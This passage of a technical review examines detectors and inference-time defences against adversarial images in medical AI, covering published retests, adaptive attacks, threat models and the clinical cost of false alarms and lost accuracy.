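A high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) means that an image's nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, which is typical of points scattered in many dimensions. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The theory is that a perturbation pushes an image off the thin surface on which normal images lie and into a region where LID is high. A related score, kernel density, measures how closely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image.

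The theory does not hold for every attack. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had made the examples on a different network (a transfer attack). This matters for a hospital with a sealed product, since an attacker without the weights would probably use a transfer attack.

LID and the Mahalanobis distance are still standard points of comparison. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) names them as the existing methods and reports that its framework matches or outperforms its baselines in simple settings, such as FGSM and BIM attacks on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on PGD examples also works well on four other kinds of attack. Neither result concerns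 medical images.

### Measuring reconstruction error

MedFedPure's detector flags scans that its network reconstructs badly. An ordinary autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild clean images, can do the same.

Autoencoders also make errors on clean images, which makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose the typical error on a clean scan is 10 brightness levels per pixel, and an attacker changes every pixel by 4 levels in a pattern unrelated to those errors. If the autoencoder's output stays the same, the typical error rises to $\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2}$, or about 10.8. The detector can pick up this increase only if the typical error varies by less than about 0.8 levels from one clean scan to another.

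MagNet, an early detector of this type, uses an autoencoder as its filter and also compares predictions before and after filtering. Xu and colleagues compared it with feature squeezing, setting both detectors to the same false-alarm rate, 0.4% on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10. MagNet flagged more of the successful attacks than squeezing did on MNIST (95.6% versus 78.8%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.5% versus 61.9%). Squeezing detected far more attacks on both datasets when it could flag about 4% or 5% of clean images.

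### What a hospital would have to hold

Detectors differ greatly in the patient data they need.

| Detector | Access to the model | Data for setting it up | What the hospital keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing or added noise | Output probabilities | Some clean scans | A threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Training scans with diagnoses, some attacked scans | Means and covariances |
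| LID or kernel density | Internal features | Training scans, some attacked scans | Features of individual scans |
| Reconstruction error | None | Many clean scans | A trained autoencoder |

Squeezing is the easiest to reconcile with privacy limits. The clean scans used to set the threshold need no diagnoses, and the hospital can delete its copies afterwards. It should first check the threshold on other scans, because the ImageNet detector flagged 8.3% of new clean images despite a target of 5%.

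The statistics for the Mahalanobis distance also pose a fairly low privacy risk. For a layer with 128 features and two diagnoses, they consist of 256 averages and 8,256 distinct covariance values. An average over thousands of patients reveals little about any one of them, though an average over three patients with a rare disease would reveal more. A vendor could compute these numbers while it still holds the training data and ship them with the model. It may not need the diagnoses, because *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) finds that a version of the score that ignores classes detects adversarial examples about as well.

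LID and kernel density are riskier because they compare the new image with individual training images. Someone with the stored features and the model could run a patient's scan through the model and look for an exact match, which would reveal with near certainty whether the scan was in the collection. A vendor that had to delete its scans when its licence ended would struggle to justify keeping those features. A hospital that still lawfully holds the scans takes on much less additional risk.

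An autoencoder raises the same questions as a purifier, since it trains on many scans and may memorise some of them.

### How detectable medical attacks are

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test of detectors on medical images. The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues: diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They attacked correctly classified images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W, then trained the detectors on some of these images and tested them on others. The full test sets contained 2,129 retinal photographs, 1,677 chest X-rays and 107 skin images.

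Besides kernel density and LID, they tried giving the features from one of the network's last layers directly to a random forest, an ordinary classifier, with no theory about what makes an image suspicious. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC across the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 99.3–100% | 100% |
| LID | 94.2–99.6% | 78.4–96.9% | 64.8–95.9% |
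| Deep features | 99.97–100% | 99.97–100% | 98.7–99.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that attacks on medical images are much easier to detect than attacks on ordinary photographs, where they say such detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. They base the comparison on earlier papers, not on photographs tested in the same way. They argue that the later layers of a medical classifier respond to only a small part of the scan, usually near the lesion, so an attack stands out because it disturbs the response over a wide area. In a photograph, the network already responds to much of the image, so the disturbance is less noticeable.

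They also report that a detector trained on FGSM or PGD recognised every other attack perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they used the same underlying images for training and testing. The detector had already seen the clean version of every test image.

A second claim in the paper, that medical classifiers are easier to fool, is also doubtful. PGD and similar attacks made the medical models almost always wrong at 1/255, and Ma and colleagues contrast this with budgets above 8/255 for natural images. But the higher figure is for attacks that must produce one particular wrong answer. When any wrong answer counted as success, Xu and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier on all 100 of their test images using BIM at about 1/255.

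The detectors also succeeded partly because the attacker wasn't trying to make the attacked scans look normal. Ma and colleagues expected that better attacks might produce features indistinguishable from those of clean scans, and later researchers built such attacks. Yao, He and Zhou (2021) report in *Medical Aegis* that attackers can evade existing medical detectors by imitating clean features.

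*Medical Aegis* proposes a detector designed for this attacker. The detector compresses the scan with JPEG, then passes features from both early and late layers to a separate detection network for each diagnosis. The early layers matter because an attacker has less control over them. With a perturbation budget of 4/256, Yao and colleagues could raise the average feature value by 481% near the end of the network, but by only 7% near the beginning. They train the detection networks against examples crafted to pass as clean.

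*Medical Aegis* detected attacked retinal images with an AUC of 100% when the attacks imitated clean features with a perturbation budget of 16/256. Four other detectors, including kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance, scored between 0.7% and 82.8%. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest scores because attacked images looked more typical than clean ones by that measure. A detector that also flagged unusually typical images would have caught them, although an attacker could then craft images with an ordinary distance.

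*Medical Aegis* leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. But much like adversarial training, it needs gradients through the classifier and training images labelled with diagnoses, so it does little for a hospital that lacks data.

### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share $p$ of scans has been attacked, the detection rate is $s$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of flagged scans that are really attacked is

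$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose one scan in 10,000 has been attacked, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 10,000 scans, it has a 95% chance of flagging the attacked one, and it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The table compares this example with the average rates two of the detectors achieved in their tests.

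| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Clean scans flagged per 10,000 | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| Added noise, medical images | 94.8% | 3.0% | 300 | 1 in 317 |
| Squeezing, ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 833 | 1 in 970 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector in the invented example could flag only about one clean scan in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a hospital would need to run about 32,000 clean scans through the detector without a false alarm. The ImageNet test of feature squeezing measured its false-alarm rate on about 450 clean images. An AUC doesn't show whether a detector achieves such a rate, because it averages over all thresholds and the hospital needs to know how the detector performs at one very strict threshold.

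The rate of one attack in 10,000 scans is a guess, and perhaps too high, because there is no confirmed attack on a clinical system in service. If the rate were one in a million, the same detector would flag about 10,000 clean scans for every attacked one.

False alarms may still be manageable. If a radiologist needs five minutes for each flagged scan, the hypothetical detector adds about eight hours of work per 10,000 scans. Some of that work may be useful even without an attack, because Lee and colleagues designed their score to pick out any image unlike the training data. A scan from an unfamiliar scanner, or one that shows a disease missing from the training data, probably needs a human reader anyway.

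Counting alarms can also reveal a campaign of attacks that no single alarm could. The hypothetical detector normally flags about 100 of every 10,000 clean scans, give or take 10. If someone attacked 100 of those 10,000 scans, the total would rise to about 194, too many to be plausibly due to chance.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over classifying attacked images correctly, though many researchers had turned to it because it looked easier. He counts a system with a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly without flagging it and, for every perturbation within the budget ε, either flags the result or classifies it correctly. If flagging clean images were allowed, a system that flagged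 everything would be perfectly robust.

Suppose such a system is robust on an image $x$ up to ε. Tramèr uses it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to flag, that is robust up to ε/2. Given an attacked image $\hat{x}$ within ε/2 of $x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it doesn't flag the image, return its answer.
2. If it does, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system doesn't flag, and return the answer for that image.

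The search always finds an image, because the clean image $x$ is within range and the system doesn't flag it. Any image $x'$ that it finds is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$, which is within ε/2 of $x$, so $x'$ is at most ε from $x$. The system is robust at that distance and didn't flag $x'$, so its answer for $x'$ must be correct. The same logic applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

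The new classifier is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network. The proof also doesn't rule out an efficient detector that succeeds where every efficient classifier fails. Tramèr doubts that computation makes such a difference, because the evidence suggests that data is the main limit on robustness. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification can need far more data than standard classification. Because the construction needs no training beyond what the detector has already had, their result also applies to robust detection, with the perturbation budget halved. A hospital with too little data for a robust classifier therefore can't solve the problem by using a detector instead.

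The theorem also gives readers a way to check published claims. Tramèr estimated a minimum for the accuracy each paper was claiming by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the error on clean images from 100%. He compared this with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. These are his results for four of the methods described above:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Accuracy implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the budget |
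|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |

Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 had results implying that a classifier more robust than any then known was possible, though none of the papers claimed this. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them. Methods with proven guarantees fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

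The same check casts doubt on *Medical Aegis*'s perfect detection score. The retinal classifier that Ma and colleagues used was 91% accurate on clean images. If the one in *Medical Aegis* is about as accurate, perfect detection at 16/256 implies that a classifier exists with roughly 90% accuracy under any attack at 8/256. The adversarially trained network that Dong and colleagues tested on a two-class retinal task was only 49.2% accurate under attack at almost the same budget. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, but the 40-point gap more likely means that the attacks on *Medical Aegis* were too weak.

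## When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the defender must specify every detail of the defence first. The attacker can then use that knowledge in any way allowed by the threat model, which states what the attacker can see and do. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can respond with a new attack. In the paper's tests, the attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works, including how it generates random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw.

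### How a weak defence can look strong

PGD finds adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. A defence can spoil this gradient without correcting any of the model's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score that is $z$ higher than the other, and a defence multiplies both scores by $k$. The loss and its gradient are

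$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-kz}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{k}{1 + e^{kz}}$$

The model picks the class with the higher score, so multiplying both scores by $k$ changes none of its answers. With $z = 1$ and $k = 1$, the gradient is −0.27, which PGD can follow. With $k = 1{,}000$, the gradient is so small that a computer stores it as zero, and PGD stays where it is. All the adversarial examples that worked before still work, and an attacker who knows about the multiplication can undo it and use PGD to find them.

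One defence that Croce and colleagues tested has a similar effect. It adjusts each image to make the model more confident in the answer it already gives, which flattens the loss but almost never changes the answer. This is why accuracy under RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, was the same with and without the defence.

Most masking is less obvious. Rounding has no useful gradient, random resizing gives a different gradient on every run, and in a long chain of calculations like DiffPure's, the gradient can shrink to nothing or become too large to use. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA for operations like rounding. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For long chains, they proposed reformulating the problem to avoid the chain.

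They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

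A test that shows any of these five signs needs a better attack, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the test is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

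An attack can also fail with a good gradient if it optimises the wrong objective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with one detector for each class. To get an image accepted, an attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector for the class the classifier predicts. In their own attack, the system's developers tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the attack's budget. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

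### What retesting found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that attacks use. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defences, whose claims held up, were both forms of adversarial training.

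Several of the seven defences leave the model's weights unchanged. PixelDefend, an early purifier, fell from a published accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9% under an adaptive attack. Accuracy with Xie and colleagues' random resizing fell from 32.8% under its developers' strongest attack to 0%, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the system got it wrong in all ten trials. Breaking the LID detector didn't require an adaptive attack, because the detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples made against the classifier alone.

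Developers responded by testing their own defences harder. Tramèr and colleagues note that almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced each one's accuracy below its published figure. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. The attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

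Two of the thirteen closely resemble defences a hospital might consider. The first, mixup inference, blends the image with several others and averages the model's outputs. It scored 63.4% against an attacker unaware of it, about 57% in its developers' adaptive test, and 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack. The base model alone scored 42.5%, so nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared.

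The second is a detector that adds random noise and checks how much the model's class scores change. Its published detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues explain that standard attacks leave an image either unusually close to the boundary between classes or unusually far from it, and the detector picks up both. They instead averaged over the noise and made images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This attack fooled the classifier every time and reduced the detection rate to 0%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise detector for medical scans relies on much the same idea, so it may well have the same weakness.

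Combining several weak defences doesn't reliably stop an attacker who knows them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on feature squeezing and on a combination of several detectors, all with small perturbations. The combinations were not much harder to defeat than their individual parts.

Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that run an optimisation on each input. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except in the second row, which uses 2/255. The 34.5% in that row comes from their own reproduction, whereas the original paper claimed 50%.

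| What the defence does | Reported | Retested | Base model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilises internal signals (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Adds corrections between layers | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Attacks the image towards no class in particular | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purifies until altered copies get the same answer | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
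| Purifies in one step with an added network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purifies until a detector finds nothing | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifies by comparison with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purifies with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The drops range from 5 to 52 points and average 22. None of the five base models that were already robust gained from the defence, and four did slightly worse with it. The last row is the most relevant to a hospital that can't retrain, because the base model in that row had no robustness of its own. The purifier added about half the robustness its developers had reported, and a stronger attack might lower the figure further.

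AutoAttack's default behaviour inflated some of the published results. When it fails to fool the base model, it returns the original image instead of the perturbed one. A tester who passes this output to the defended system is then mostly testing it on clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% when tested this way and 52.2% against an attack that kept every perturbation.

In tests from 2025 and 2026, attackers who knew the defence mostly still defeated it. DiffBreak defeated a version of DiffPure, and Koziak and Guo defeated their own system, SAFER. Lao and colleagues' method of averaging inside the network is a partial exception, but only on a network that had already been adversarially trained.

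### Five medical defences

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, carried out the most direct test in medicine. The work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in its published form in 2024. They rebuilt five defences from papers at established conferences:

- **MGM** is a detector that learns the normal range of signals in the network's last hidden layer from clean scans and flags scans outside it.
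- **GMM** learns a separate range for each diagnosis and also uses adversarial training.
- **The ensemble** averages the predictions of several networks, trained partly on adversarial examples.
- **The denoiser** is a noise-removing network built into the classifier and trained with it.
- **RBF** adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond to how close a signal is to learned reference points.

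They first repeated the attacks from the original papers and got similar results. They then attacked the defences with full or partial knowledge of how the defences worked, within the same perturbation limits. Scores are accuracies, except in the last two rows, which give Dice scores out of 100.

| Defence | Task | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Defended, original attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
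|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Pneumonia on X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF | Chest X-rays, any finding | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Pneumonia on X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retinal cross-sections | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF | Brain MRI outlines | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
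| RBF | Skin lesion outlines | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

Accuracy averaged 50 points lower under the adaptive attacks than under the original ones. Levy and colleagues give the corresponding loss for outlining as 30%, but the two rows in their table average 41 points. GMM and RBF kept between 14% and 23% accuracy, apparently because their gradients were harder to compute. RBF's remaining 22.9% on the chest X-ray task is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

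Of the study's five defences, only MGM works at inference time and leaves the trained model unchanged. The other four rebuild or retrain the network. Under the adaptive attack, MGM's AUC fell to 0, which means that the detector rated every attacked scan as more normal than every clean one. Levy and colleagues made the attack images using a simplified version of the detector with a more stable gradient, and the images also fooled the real detector.

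The denoiser's developers had claimed protection only against attackers without the weights, so Levy and colleagues trained their own networks with the same defence and attacked those. The resulting images reduced the target's accuracy to 3%. They kept only the most effective images for the final test, so the figure overstates the attack's strength if they left out any scans. Even so, knowing the type of defence seems to have been enough to do great damage without access to the model.

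The rebuilt versions may differ from the originals, because Levy and colleagues substituted other networks in the ensemble and RBF when the published designs performed poorly on their data. RBF made the chest X-ray classifier less accurate even under the original attack, so its result there may reflect a poor fit between the defence and the task.

### Which attacker to assume

Most security researchers would judge a defence by how well it holds up once attackers know how it works. Cryptographers have similarly held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In a randomised defence, the random numbers serve as the key, so Athalye and colleagues withhold them from the attacker. The method is harder to keep secret. Levy and colleagues point out that an attacker can often buy a medical AI product and extract the model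 from it. A defence may also stay in service for years, which gives an attacker time to study it and choose when to act.

The attacker may not need to identify the defence correctly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that examples designed to beat one defence also worked against several others.

Two of the 2026 papers assume a less informed attacker. In their thyroid study, Dietrich and McShannon argue that hospitals add defences after training and that attackers won't know about them. Malik and colleagues argue that attackers typically work from a public model, such as CLIP, and don't know what surrounds it in deployment. This reasonably describes someone who downloads a model, runs a standard attack and submits the result.

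Malik and colleagues add that the assumption suits their system because its gate only detects attacks and doesn't modify the image. That doesn't justify the assumption, because an image that gets past the gate goes to plain CLIP, which has almost no resistance to attack, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated a noise detector that worked on a similar principle. Malik and colleagues also tried an EOT version of PGD, and accuracy was only about 2 to 5 points lower than under ordinary PGD. But they appear to have made those examples against CLIP alone too, so the attack wasn't designed to evade the gate.

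Part of the disagreement is about how common informed attackers are. If a share $q$ of attacks comes from people who know the defence, the expected accuracy on attacked scans is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{fixed}} + q\,A_{\text{adaptive}}$$

With MGM's figures of 90.4% against uninformed attacks and 4% against informed ones, the average is 82% if one attack in ten is informed and 47% if half are. Neither side estimates $q$, the share of attacks that are informed. That share is also unlikely to stay constant, because when a defence blocks uninformed attacks, persistent attackers have a reason to find out why they failed.

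### An insider, an outsider and a vendor

An insider at a hospital may be able to learn which product and which defence are in use. A system administrator could read the configuration and perhaps copy the software, while a radiographer might only be able to submit scans and see the results. The hospital should assume that the administrator knows every detail of the product and the defence. However, someone with that much access could often change a scan's report directly, so they would mainly use an adversarial example where a direct change would leave a trace.

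To judge the defence, a particular hospital would need its access records and the results of a suitable test. The records would show whether anyone who can alter scans can also run the system privately as often as they like. If so, the defence needs a white-box adaptive test with its exact settings. If not, it needs a test against an attacker with limited queries.

The attacker in the thyroid study is an outsider with a few hundred queries. Dietrich and McShannon wanted to represent attacks through an online service or a device in clinical use, but their attacker queried only the undefended model. If a service has a filter in front of it, the answers an attacker receives already reflect the filter's effect, so the search adapts to the filter even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. The study's fixed attack is realistic only if the outsider can query an undefended copy, or did so before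 the hospital added the defence.

Gradient masking would not help against the thyroid attacks, because they don't use gradients. The denoising filter always gives the same output for the same image, so the attacker would see the true effect of each change. The two randomised defences would give slightly different outputs each time, so the attacker might waste some queries.

Dietrich and McShannon could settle this by rerunning their attacks and sending the same 500 queries per image through each defence. For the 31 test images, each attack would need 15,500 queries per defence, or 77,500 model runs if the defence makes five copies of each query, which is a modest amount of computing. The test should also include larger numbers of queries, since Croce and colleagues allowed RayS 10,000.

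Athalye and colleagues consider artificial limits on an attacker's computing power meaningless, but a service can enforce a query limit, although this doesn't restrict what the attacker does elsewhere. As the denoiser test suggests, an outsider could train substitute models with a likely defence and save the queries for checking the results. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail in the white-box setting might still hold against this kind of attacker, who knows the defence but lacks the weights. It tests nine defences against attackers of varying strength, which is the comparison that medical studies need.

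However, an outsider who prepares one image on a public model and submits it once, without getting feedback, is close to the attacker that Malik and colleagues describe, so their results are informative for that case.

A vendor whose pipeline is documented for regulators can rely less on secrecy and should assume that attackers know the defence. Employees, contractors and reviewers will have seen the full description, even if it isn't public. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes summaries of many devices it clears but withholds trade secrets. Anyone who can buy the product can also study it. One successful attack could work at every hospital that uses the same version, and the vendor may need new approval before it can change the defence.

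An independent team could test that assumption by buying the product and seeing how much of the pipeline it can recover. Whatever the result, the vendor should also give a team the weights, code and documentation, and publish the accuracy that remains under attack. If a defence works only while its design is secret, the vendor should state this so that hospitals know how a leak would affect them.

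### What a sound evaluation reports

No standard program can do this work on its own. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defence completely. They observe that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A sound evaluation therefore reports the following:

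- **The attacker's knowledge and access.** This covers the weights, the defence, the training data, the random numbers, the number of queries, and whether a query returns probabilities or only a label.
- **The complete defence.** Other researchers need its settings, and preferably its code and trained models, to attack it themselves.
- **The base model under the same attack.** Without this figure, readers can't tell whether the defence adds anything. Clean accuracy belongs alongside it, with and without the defence.
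- **A fixed attack, as a first check.** The tester should confirm that the software has not replaced failed perturbations with clean images.
- **An attack on the whole system.** It should do at least as much damage as the fixed attack. If it does less, the attack is faulty.
- **An attack without gradients.** The tester should give it enough queries that more of them no longer help.
- **The effect of randomness.** The attack should average over random draws at each step, and the tester should run each image several times. One randomised defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by simply resubmitting the same image.
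- **Several perturbation budgets.** The largest should be big enough to destroy any image, at which point accuracy should be no better than guessing.
- **The worst result for each image.** An image counts as correctly classified only if the system withstands every attack in the test.
- **The reason for stopping.** Tramèr and colleagues, for example, doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts against one defence, and its accuracy fell by only one more point.

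## Running a defence in a clinic

Suppose a clinic runs 50,000 scans a year through a diagnostic model and wants to put an inference-time defence in front of it. The defence will process every scan, even if nobody attacks the clinic, so its drawbacks in everyday use matter as much as its accuracy under attack.

### Delay and computing cost

If the clinic is open ten hours a day for 250 days a year, a scan arrives every three minutes on average. A blur or a median filter takes a fraction of a second. MedRDF's vote over 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per X-ray, or about 53 hours of processor time a year. DiffPure, at 17.1 seconds per image, would need about 238 hours, so one graphics processor could handle either.

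CT needs much more computation. At DiffPure's speed, a scan with 300 slices takes 86 minutes on one processor, so a clinic that did only CT would need 29 processors to keep up. Dividing each scan's slices among them would cut the wait to about three minutes, but the clinic would need spare capacity for busy hours because a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait in a queue.

Voting can be expensive for a clinic that pays for each query. If the clinic reads 50,000 scans a year, voting over 10,000 copies of each takes 500 million queries. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $500,000 a year, compared with $5,000 for 100 copies and $50 for no vote.

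The clinic must also decide what happens to scans when the defence stops running. If they go straight to the model, an attacker who can crash the defence can bypass it, but if they are held until the defence is running again, a software fault stops the service.

### Who bears the loss on clean scans

At 50,000 scans a year, a one-point loss of clean accuracy means about 500 extra wrong answers, and these may not be spread evenly across scans. Filters and purifiers tend to erase small, faint findings. If 2% of the scans, or 1,000, show small lesions and all 500 errors occur on them, accuracy on those scans drops by 50 points while overall accuracy drops by one.

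A defence may also work better for some patient groups than others, for example if a purifier's training images came mostly from adults or from one make of scanner. Published tests of these defences rarely report results by patient group, so the clinic would have to measure any difference itself. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. The same breakdown would also work for testing a filter.

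Such a test needs many scans with known diagnoses. Suppose the filter turns a right answer into a wrong one on 2% of scans and does the reverse on 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the net loss of one point, the clinic needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.03 - 0.01^2}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

scans. To detect the same loss in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would need a random sample ten times as large, or 2,300 scans chosen from that group.

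Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) point out in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that calling a healthy scan abnormal may be far more or less serious than calling an abnormal scan healthy. In their example, a model gets 85 of 100 scans right but finds only 5 of the 10 that show disease. The clinic should therefore count missed disease separately from false positives.

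A clinic needs to keep testing a defence after installing it. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that models can deteriorate when equipment, patients or procedures change, and that detecting this requires regularly comparing the models' results with diagnoses made by people. A filter tuned to one scanner could also fail when the clinic buys another.

### Who reads the flagged scans

A detector shifts some of the work from computers to radiologists. Levy and colleagues set the MGM detector to flag 5% of clean scans. In this clinic, that would be 2,500 scans a year, or ten per working day. At five minutes each, radiologists would spend about 208 hours a year reading them, nearly all of it on false alarms.

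Before it switches the detector on, the clinic needs to assign people to review flagged scans, including on nights and weekends. Radiologists are in short supply worldwide, as Kulkarni and colleagues note. If the clinic uses the model because it has no radiologist on site, it will have to send flagged scans elsewhere and wait for an answer.

The FDA's draft recommends testing how well a device performs alone and how well doctors perform with it. For a detector, that means checking whether radiologists diagnose flagged scans correctly. Seeing a wrong answer from the model may sway a radiologist, so when a scan is flagged, the clinic should probably hide the model's answer until the radiologist has read the scan.

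### When the defence prevents more errors than it causes

Let $N$ be the number of scans a year and $p$ the share that someone has attacked. The defence lowers accuracy on clean scans by $c$ and raises it on attacked scans by $g$. It prevents $Npg$ errors and causes $N(1-p)c$, so it breaks even when

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If attackers alter 50 of the clinic's 50,000 scans and the defence raises accuracy on those by 90 percentage points, it prevents 45 errors. If it also lowers accuracy on the other 49,950 scans by one point, it causes about 500 errors, for a net increase of about 455.

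The table shows the break-even point for several gains, each with a one-point loss on clean scans. The MGM gains come from tests by Levy and colleagues, and the purifier is the generative one that Croce and colleagues retested on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Gain on attacked scans | Break-even attack rate | Attacked scans a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary perfect defence | 100 points | 0.99% | 495 |
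| MGM, original attack | 90.4 points | 1.09% | 547 |
| Purifier, retested | 33.7 points | 2.88% | 1,441 |
| MGM, adaptive attack | 4 points | 20% | 10,000 |

Even with a perfect defence, a one-point loss is justified only if the clinic receives nearly ten attacked scans a week. With no confirmed attack on record, an ordinary clinic has little reason to assume a rate that high.

If an error caused by an attack is $w$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even rate becomes $c/(c+wg)$. With a gain of 90 points, the defence breaks even at about 56 attacked scans a year if $w$ is 10, and at about 6 if $w$ is 100. A high $w$ makes sense if attackers hide cancers while the filter's mistakes mostly send healthy people for a second look. But if the filter erases small tumours, its mistakes may be just as harmful as the errors caused by attacks.

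Filtering only suspicious scans would also help. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacked scans and 1% of clean ones, and the filter processes only those. If filtering lowers accuracy on the flagged clean scans by one point, it causes about 5 errors a year instead of 500, and the break-even point falls to about 6 attacked scans. This estimate is optimistic, because detectors tend to flag unusual scans, which the filter may handle badly, and an attacker may evade the detector. On photographs, the drift gate that Malik and colleagues tested still lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

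A clinic could also leave the defence off until it suspects a campaign of attacks. In a month with about 4,170 scans, a perfect defence would break even at 41 attacked scans.

### Changing a cleared device in the United States

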